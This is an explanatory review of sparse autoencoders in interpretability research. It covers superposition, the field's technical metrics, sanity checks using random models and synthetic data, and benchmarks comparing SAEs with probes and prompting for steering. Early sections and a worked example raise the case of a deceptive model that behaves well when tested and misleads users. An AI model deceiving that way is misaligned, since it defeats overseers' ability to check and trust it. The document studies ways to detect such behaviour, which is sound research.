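# Why better interpretability methods have not always produced useful results

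## Interpretability methods and the metrics used to improve them

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure by breaking the model's internal computation into parts people can understand. Since 2023, much of this work has centred on one tool, the sparse autoencoder, which researchers have improved mostly by raising scores of its internal quality. Those scores involve no outside task, so they can rise for years without anyone learning whether the tool has become more useful.

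### What the field set out to deliver

Interpretability research has had practical goals from the start. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) pools the views of researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and more than a dozen other institutions. Their goals are to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit a model's internals to change its behaviour, predict what it will do in untested situations, improve its training, and extract knowledge that it has and people lack. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal.

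Deception is the standard example of a problem that seems to require looking inside a model. A deceptive model would also behave well when people test it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives this argument and several others in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers now find jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, by chance and one at a time, and seeing the model's internals might let them block the whole class. Lenders cannot use an opaque model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. In the long run, Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would find most of a model's faults before release. He also concedes that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value."

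Some researchers wanted more than a good diagnostic. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) was guided by the aim of making claims of the form "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot support such a claim because it measures average performance on a sample of inputs, while the claim covers every input, including those unlike any in the sample. If researchers had a complete list of the things a model can represent, they could perhaps check the list instead of the inputs. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative, but it explains much of the work that followed, because a complete list is useful only if it contains the right items.

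### From neurons to features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, and each position in the list is roughly a neuron. The obvious way to study a network is one neuron at a time, and this worked surprisingly well on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, to dog heads and to cars. They also traced the connections between neurons and found that one car neuron receives strong input from wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view and from window detectors at the top. They called a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. To test their explanation of the curve detectors, they used it to set all the weights by hand, and the handmade version largely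 reproduced the original.

Other neurons in the same network had no single meaning. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. The problem was worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

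The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. A feature here is a concept or property that the model represents in its activations. For example, a layer with two neurons can carry three features if each has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction reads that feature back. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, its projection is 1 and the other two are −1/2. A common network operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes both errors and leaves the correct value for all three features. If two features are present, each at strength 1, the projections are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features come back at half strength.

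The trick therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, set out the general version, in which a list of features $x$ passes through a narrower layer $h$ and back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Training this toy model to make $x'$ match $x$, with more weight on the important features, produces overlapping directions when the features are sparse enough. A very large number of these directions can fit, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

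This picture shaped research priorities in 2023, though researchers have since disputed how well it fits real models. If features overlap, neurons are the wrong parts to divide a model into, and every plan that starts from a list of parts has to wait until someone finds the right ones. Olah likewise described the research at the time as a foundation, with safety applications to be built on it later.

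### Probes, steering and circuits

Several simpler methods do not require a full list of a model's parts, and they are the baselines a newer method has to beat.

A linear probe detects one property that the researcher names in advance. The researcher collects texts with and without the property, labels them, runs the model on them and records the activation $x$ at one layer for each text. The probe is then a simple classifier,

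$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where fitting to the labels chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Once trained, a probe costs almost nothing to run. It does need labels, and it finds correlation only. Olah gives a case where that misleads: just before an image model forms its dog-head detector, it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe can combine these into an accurate "dog head" signal at a layer where the model itself has no such feature yet.

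Steering changes behaviour instead of detecting a property. The researcher picks a direction $v$, for instance the average activation on texts with the property minus the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the property, and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it. In its best-known demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

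To trace a circuit, researchers need to know which internal parts of the model an answer depends on. The standard method, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, is to run the model on "the capital of France is", replace one component's activation with the value it takes on "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that component carries information about the country. Repeating this for many components, and for the connections between them, gives a map of steps. In Amodei's example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

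### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active units drawn from a very large set, in the hope that each unit will correspond to one readable feature. The reasoning is that if the model packs many sparse features into few neurons, as superposition proposes, then searching for a sparse description in a larger space might separate them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and the Anthropic team around Bricken applied the method to language models at about the same time.

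Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard design. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes how active each unit is:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those units:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

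Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one unit's direction in the model's activation space, with its length fixed at 1. This is also what makes a unit usable for steering, since its column can serve as $v$. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths of all active units multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

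The penalty makes reconstruction less accurate, as an example with a single unit shows. Say the activation has size $a$ along the unit's direction, and the unit reconstructs it with strength $f$. The loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. The penalty therefore switches off any unit whose contribution is weaker than $\lambda/2$, as intended, but it also makes every remaining unit too weak by the same amount. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE gives the unit a strength of 1/2, although a strength of 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this shrinkage, and they built a variant, the Gated SAE, to remove most of it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) instead uses a TopK design, which keeps the $k$ strongest units,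 sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

Raising $\lambda$ (or lowering $k$) makes the description shorter and the reconstruction worse. Researchers impose sparsity on the assumption that a description with few active units will be easier to read.

SAEs grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model, and the one they studied in most detail turned 512 neurons into 4,096 units. Within a year, Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4, and Anthropic had extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

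### The technical metrics

It is hard to tell a good SAE from a bad one, because an SAE can have millions of units and there is no known list of what a language model represents to check them against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure to guide their work and reported that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory." Instead, they read units by hand, counted how often units fired, checked the reconstruction error, and practised on toy models where they knew the answer. Later researchers mainly used four technical metrics.

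**Number of active units (L0).** This is the average count of units that are not zero on a given input:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

Lower is sparser. Values between about 20 and 200 are typical.

**Explained variance.** This is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction keeps, measured against the crude strategy of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

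$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

**Loss recovered.** Explained variance treats all errors of equal size alike, although the model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Loss recovered measures the damage to the model instead. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and lower is better. Researchers measure the loss three times: with the model untouched ($L_{\text{orig}}$), with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation ($L_{\text{SAE}}$), and with the activation deleted, that is, set to zero ($L_{\text{del}}$). Then

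$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{del}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{del}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

**Automated interpretability scores.** These are meant to measure readability, and the idea goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. One language model reads texts on which a unit is active and writes a short description, such as "words for positions in American football". A language model then gets only the description and predicts where the unit will be active in new texts. In the original form, simulation, it predicts a strength $\hat{a}$ for every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths $a$:

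$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,\hat{a})}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_{\hat{a}}}$$

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) added versions that require less compute. In detection, the judge sorts whole passages into those that activate the unit and those that do not. In fuzzing, the judge is given passages with certain words marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. The simplest score for either is the share of correct answers.

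A description can score well on simulation and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", yet the description "the word stop" scored highly. The scores are also noisy. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that choices such as which example texts to draw affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did.

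### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A language model has a loss of 3.0. With an SAE's reconstruction inserted at one layer, the loss is 3.3. With that layer's activations deleted, it is 13.0. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{13.0 - 3.3}{13.0 - 3.0} = \frac{9.7}{10.0} = 97\%$$

The 97% is weak evidence that the SAE has captured nearly everything, because much of it comes from the high loss of 13.0 after deleting the activations. If the model chooses among 50,000 possible tokens, guessing blindly would give a loss of about 10.8, so deletion made the model worse than blind guessing. Almost any sensible reconstruction would score well against that baseline. If deletion had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same SAE, doing the same damage, would have scored (4.0 − 3.3)/(4.0 − 3.0) = 70%.

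The 16-million-unit SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this metric. They thought this score made the SAE look better than it was, so they also reported that GPT-4, with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

A more serious problem, which a fairer baseline would not fix, is that the score is an average over ordinary text. Suppose the team with the invented SAE wants to catch the model deceiving a user, and the relevant feature matters on one token in 10,000. If the SAE misses that feature completely and the loss on those tokens rises by 5.0, the average loss rises by 0.0005 and loss recovered falls by 0.005 percentage points. Nobody would notice so small a change, but the SAE would be useless for detecting the deception.

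The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret the units. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited units could have a separate unit for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active unit, so its L0, explained variance and loss recovered would all be ideal, but it would only be a numbered list of the model's activations.

To find out whether the SAE can catch deception, the team has to run a different experiment. It has to collect texts in which the model deceives and texts in which it does not, then check whether any unit distinguishes them. Anyone can then use the same labelled texts to train a linear probe in minutes, as an alternative to the SAE.

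### Better scores, unknown use

Suppose the same team then improves its design, so that the loss with the reconstruction inserted drops from 3.3 to 3.15 and the number of active units falls from 100 to 60. Loss recovered rises to 98.5%. By the field's usual standard, this is clear and publishable progress, but the team knows no more about catching deception than it did before. A method can improve on every technical metric while its usefulness stays unknown, because computing those metrics doesn't involve using the method for a practical task.

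Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the Gated SAE needed about half as many active units as the standard design for a comparable reconstruction, a large gain on the metrics. They also had human raters judge the units blind, a step many papers skipped. The raters found the two designs similarly readable, and the study could not establish that either was better. These ratings measured how readable the units were, not how useful they were for a task.

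In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) say that most work on improving SAEs mainly measured reconstruction at a given sparsity, which they call "necessary but not sufficient". Good reconstruction does seem necessary for a full account of a model, since an SAE that badly damages the model's predictions has missed something, but it is less obviously necessary for someone who needs only one good unit. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) observes, designs advance through many small comparisons on such proxies, and each new design builds on the last winner, so the whole sequence depends on the proxies ranking designs correctly.

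In 2020 Olah and colleagues complained that people too often judged interpretability methods by whether they were useful rather than by whether they yielded true statements, and they wanted the field to adopt the standards of a natural science. The metrics that came to dominate SAE research measure neither usefulness nor truth very directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and separated four things an SAE might achieve: recovering the structure that is really there, having units whose descriptions predict something, identifying computations the model actually uses, and helping with a stated task. An SAE can achieve several of these at once, but their definitions don't guarantee that achieving one means achieving another.

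When a method disappoints, then, it helps to ask which of several quite different things has gone wrong.

An interpretability method may give a false explanation. Sharkey and colleagues recount a study in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction inside a language model, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. At most one of those interpretations could have been complete. Better methods and stricter checks are the right response to this problem, and improving accuracy may well make the results more useful.

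A method can also be accurate but not useful. The account of curve detectors in InceptionV1 is among the best supported in the field, but it is hard to name a practical task that needs it. Making the account more accurate would not help without a problem for which the knowledge matters. Sharkey and colleagues warn that research on convenient small models risks "merely making true statements about neural network structure".

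A method can also be useful but no better than a simpler alternative. One of the units that Bricken and colleagues found fires on Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active, so the unit would make a decent detector of Arabic. A few lines of code that look up which alphabet a character belongs to would detect it better, with almost no computation. Bricken and colleagues knew this, and chose the example because they could use the lookup to check the unit. But showing that a unit detects Arabic, or that steering with it produces Arabic, only shows that the method works, not that it improves on simpler alternatives. Sharkey and colleagues treat success at an engineering goal as one standard of evidence and success in fair competition with relevant baselines as a higher one, which they note few studies had attempted to meet.

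A method can be useful without being accurate. Olah's dog-head probe gives a wrong account of the layer it reads, but it would still be a good way to find pictures of dogs. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about SAEs, whose units can remain useful for controlling a model even after they turn out not to play their supposed role in its computation.

Whether a method that uses fewer resources can replace an SAE also depends on the task. A probe needs a named property and labelled examples of it. An SAE needs neither, so it could in principle find a property that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe cannot do.

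## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of what a language model represents, so researchers can't check an SAE's output directly. Instead, they build test cases in which they know what a good method should find, or know that there is little to find. A well-known early example involved saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels an image classifier's decision supposedly depended on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the classifier has learned should change a lot when the trained weights are replaced, but some kinds of map barely changed.

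An explanation that fails the check has a serious flaw, because it can't depend much on what the model learned. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model, which is also true of many explanations that nobody can use.

### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAEs. They copied Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, replacing the weights with random ones of the same average and spread. They then trained SAEs on the originals and the copies, and scored 100 units from each SAE by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether marked words fit a unit's description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. When the researchers fed a model fresh random noise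 for every word, the scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring could still detect a complete lack of structure.

A network with random weights can have readable units because it still processes real text. The word "file" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and much of that regularity survives a random transformation. An SAE can therefore find a unit that fires on "file", and a judge can easily apply the description "the word file". Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each unit. In trained models, but not in randomised ones, the units became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model were building up more abstract concepts. The SAEs had found different things in the two kinds of model, but the average score did not show this.

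Replies to the first version of the study raised much the same point. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online forum discussion, one commenter noted that all three features sampled from the randomised model were single-token features. Another person quoted there blamed the evaluation methodology and offered to bet that SAE features from random networks were "qualitatively much worse". In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had tested a one-layer model with random weights and could make little sense of any units except the single-token ones.

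The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Researchers had been comparing SAEs by their average interpretability scores, but Heap and colleagues' result means that a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

### Synthetic data with known features

A more demanding test is to invent the features, mix them into artificial activations and see whether an SAE can recover them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this on a larger scale than most earlier studies. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

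$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had every advantage: the data really were sparse sums of directions, as superposition proposes, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 units and a target of 20 active ones.

The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction $d_j$ pointed nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity above 0.8:

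$$\max_j \cos(f_i, d_j) > 0.8$$

Features in real models seem to vary widely in how often they occur, so in the main version the frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for switching each unit on, recovered 225 of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest units across a batch of inputs, recovered 297.

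These numbers are compatible because a feature contributes to explained variance each time it occurs but to recovery only once. At the frequencies used in this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences. An SAE that learned only those features would explain more than half of the variance. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, and training did little to reward learning the others.

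Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. In a simpler version where every feature was equally common, JumpReLU and BatchTopK both still explained 67% of the variance while recovering 3 of the 3,200 features. This is possible because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can be combined in many ways to build nearly the same activation. Among 3,200 random directions, the best match for any target direction typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and subtracting that match removes about 12% of the squared error. Repeating this with 20 units removes most of the error, even if none of them is a true feature. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the units match the features used to build the activation.

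The fourth design, TopK, recovered features much better, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues also ran all four designs on SynthSAEBench, a more elaborate synthetic dataset with correlated features. With 20 active units, TopK had both the best reconstruction (90% of variance) and the best average match to the true features (a cosine of 0.64), followed by JumpReLU (84% and 0.44), BatchTopK (80% and 0.32) and Matryoshka (77% and 0.31). The order is the same on both measures, so explained variance was a reasonable guide to which SAE was better on this dataset, but it indicated very little about how well any of them recovered the true features.

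It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The main test assumed that features occur independently, but real features do not. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, but nobody knows whether language models have 32 features per dimension, or whether all their features are directions. Earlier synthetic tests, which mostly used about two features per dimension, had given much better results. Heap and colleagues reproduced one such test and found that SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range.

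Researchers can look for the same problem in a real model without knowing its features. If an SAE finds the model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared such SAEs on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 units, and found that they shared only 30% of their features. TopK, which did best on synthetic data, was less consistent across runs than the original ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's units are better seen as a useful way to divide up activations than as a complete list of what the model uses. This leaves open whether the units are good enough for a particular task.

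### SAEs with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues took a different approach and prevented the SAE from learning part of what it is supposed to learn. Normally an SAE learns both the direction of each unit (in the decoder) and which inputs activate the unit (in the encoder). They trained three restricted versions:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every unit's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns normally.
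- The Frozen Encoder keeps the pattern to which each unit responds random, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

The soft version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of a training run, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

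The researchers trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens, mainly using the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They compared the SAEs on explained variance, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few units can detect a labelled concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether changing some units can alter one fact without altering related ones. For example, the edited model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

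The headline result was that the baselines matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each of these pairs uses whichever baseline did best on that measure. The full results for the BatchTopK design show that no single baseline did well throughout:

| SAE version | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Causal editing |
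|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

These scores also need to be compared with what a useless method would get. Random guessing gives 0.5 on probing. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5 because it succeeds completely at the second. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, where the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. The editing test could hardly have separated a good SAE from a useless one on that model. It was better able to do so on Gemma, where the Frozen Decoder scored 0.55, not much better than doing nothing.

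The close matches in editing thus depend on the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so the decoder may be learning a fair amount. But when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which caps that alignment at about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the one-unit probing score to 0.64. Partial learning probably explains only part of the result.

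Across three model layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in one-unit probing and 20 of 30 in editing. With only three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the baselines did as well. The trained SAEs were therefore better than random overall, but the results also show that an SAE can get most of the way to a respectable score without having learned its directions. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

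The researchers themselves moved in this direction. In their February 2026 preprint, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they concluded instead that current metrics are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they offered the baselines as a routine check for new designs.

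### Whether gains carried over to other measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether SAEs that do well on the usual metrics also do well on others. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including reconstruction, automated interpretability, probing, editing and the removal of dangerous knowledge. Gains on the usual metrics did not reliably come with gains on the others.

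The clearest case was Matryoshka, which trains nested SAEs of increasing size together so that broad concepts keep their own units alongside narrow ones. It was somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK at reconstructing activations, the field's usual standard, but it scored best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity.

Similarly, increasing the number of units from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved both reconstruction and automated interpretability, but it made feature absorption worse. Absorption happens when a unit for a general concept fails to fire on some examples because more specific units have taken them over. A unit for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower when only a unit for the specific word is active than when a unit for its first letter is active too. These gaps matter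 to anyone using the unit as a detector, but the reconstruction and automated interpretability scores don't reveal them.

A gain on one measure may fail to appear on another because the first measure is a bad guide or because the second is. David Chanin, one of SAEBench's creators, examined the second possibility in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, partly by running the tests on synthetic data. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and added a perfect one, built directly from the true features. Two of the measures on which Matryoshka had won did badly.

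The spurious correlation removal test starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong clue, such as gender when identifying a person's profession. The tester switches off the SAE units most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier improves. At the standard setting of 10 units, this test ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 units switched off, better SAEs tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64 with true quality). A second test, targeted probe perturbation, had essentially no correlation with true quality at its standard setting. On a real model, with 500 units switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

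Sparse probing was much more reliable, and its scores mostly rose with true quality. Chanin could not check causal editing this way because it needs a real language model, and left out absorption because it measures one specific fault. About three measures now support Matryoshka's advantage instead of five, so a weaker form of SAEBench's general finding still holds.

Chanin also found that different metrics' rankings of very different SAEs were moderately correlated (0.44 on average), but their rankings of variants of one design were almost uncorrelated (0.08). On several metrics, a different variant scored best in each of three training runs. Most published improvements are closer to variants of one design, so a series of small gains on such metrics could add up to very little, even if every researcher reported the scores honestly.

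### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

A direct way to test whether more readable SAEs are more useful is to score many of them on readability and on performance at some task, then compare the rankings. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five designs at six levels of sparsity.

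For interpretability, they scored 1,000 units per SAE by detection, in which a language model predicts from a unit's description which passages activate it. For steering, the researchers picked 100 of the described units and amplified each one while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model judged the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the unit's concept ($C$), still followed the instruction ($I$) and were fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

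$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which is close to zero if any one of the three is. Amplifying a "cake" unit until the model writes only "cake" therefore earns almost nothing. The researchers tried six strengths for each unit, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this takes every pair of SAEs and computes

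$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of the 90 SAEs, the more interpretable one would also be better for steering about 65% of the time. That is better than chance, but a developer who chose SAEs by interpretability would often pick the worse one.

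The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. It was 0.54 at about 50 active units, 0.35 at 80, and 0.18 at both 160 and 320. Above 320 it was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. The correlation also varied by model, from 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 on Qwen, and by SAE design. Four of the five designs had correlations between 0.32 and 0.42, while the Gated SAE's correlation of −0.20 was also indistinguishable from zero.

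Within groups of equally sparse SAEs, the correlation between readability and steering scores averaged only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from sparsity affecting both scores. If so, making an SAE more readable without changing its sparsity might do little to improve steering.

Wang and colleagues suspected that units with no real influence on the model's output were obscuring the relationship between interpretability and steering. They amplified each unit, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and kept the units with large effects. Steering improved greatly, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B. But its correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. TopK was an exception, with a correlation of 0.47.

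They take this as a sign that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the units that matter most. Their data don't quite establish that, because the interpretability score still covered the whole SAE, while the new steering score covered only the selected units. The selected units might be more or less readable than average. It is safer to conclude that anyone choosing units for steering should test how each one affects the model's output, because the SAE's average readability will not identify the useful ones.

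The study also tested only one use, steering. Wang and colleagues still expect readable descriptions to help with other work, such as filtering training data, where a person must understand what a unit represents to decide what to do with it. Choosing the best of 90 SAEs would also not make SAEs a good way to steer. Even after selection, the average scores on the three models were between 0.29 and 0.40 out of a possible 2.

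## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

### Steering

A steering score of 0.4 out of 2 is hard to interpret without other methods' scores for comparison. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods using the same kind of score, including the method most users would try first, asking the model for what they want.

The researchers took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B from published descriptions of SAE units, so every concept had a unit that supposedly represented it. For methods that need labelled data, they used language models to generate 144 examples per concept, at a cost of less than one cent. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

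| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, unit chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains a single direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means, the basic steering method, subtracts one average activation from another.

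Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE on steering. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting reached about 1.07 and the SAE stayed below 0.2.

Much of the SAE's weakness in detection came from the descriptions of its units. When the researchers used the labelled examples to pick the unit, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable unit often existed but had the wrong description. Counting words did about as well, which suggests that the generated texts were easy to tell apart. However, the units chosen this way were no better for steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept evidently does not always produce it.

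Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, thought this explained the poor steering scores. They describe a unit in an early layer that fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". Amplifying a unit in a later layer, which promotes words about hair, produced fluent sentences about hair. To find units of the second kind, they list the tokens that a unit's direction should promote, amplify the unit once after the neutral opening "In my experience,", and compute

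$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Arad and colleagues kept only SAE units with a score of at least 0.1. On the two layers of Gemma-2-9B used in AxBench, these units had steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs in AxBench. The claim of a two- to threefold improvement comes from this comparison. However, their set-up scored 0.293 and 0.387 before filtering, so choosing better units explains less than a doubling at one layer and a gain of about a fifth at the other. The filter also drops every concept whose unit fails it, while the averages for other methods cover all the concepts. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the filtered units.

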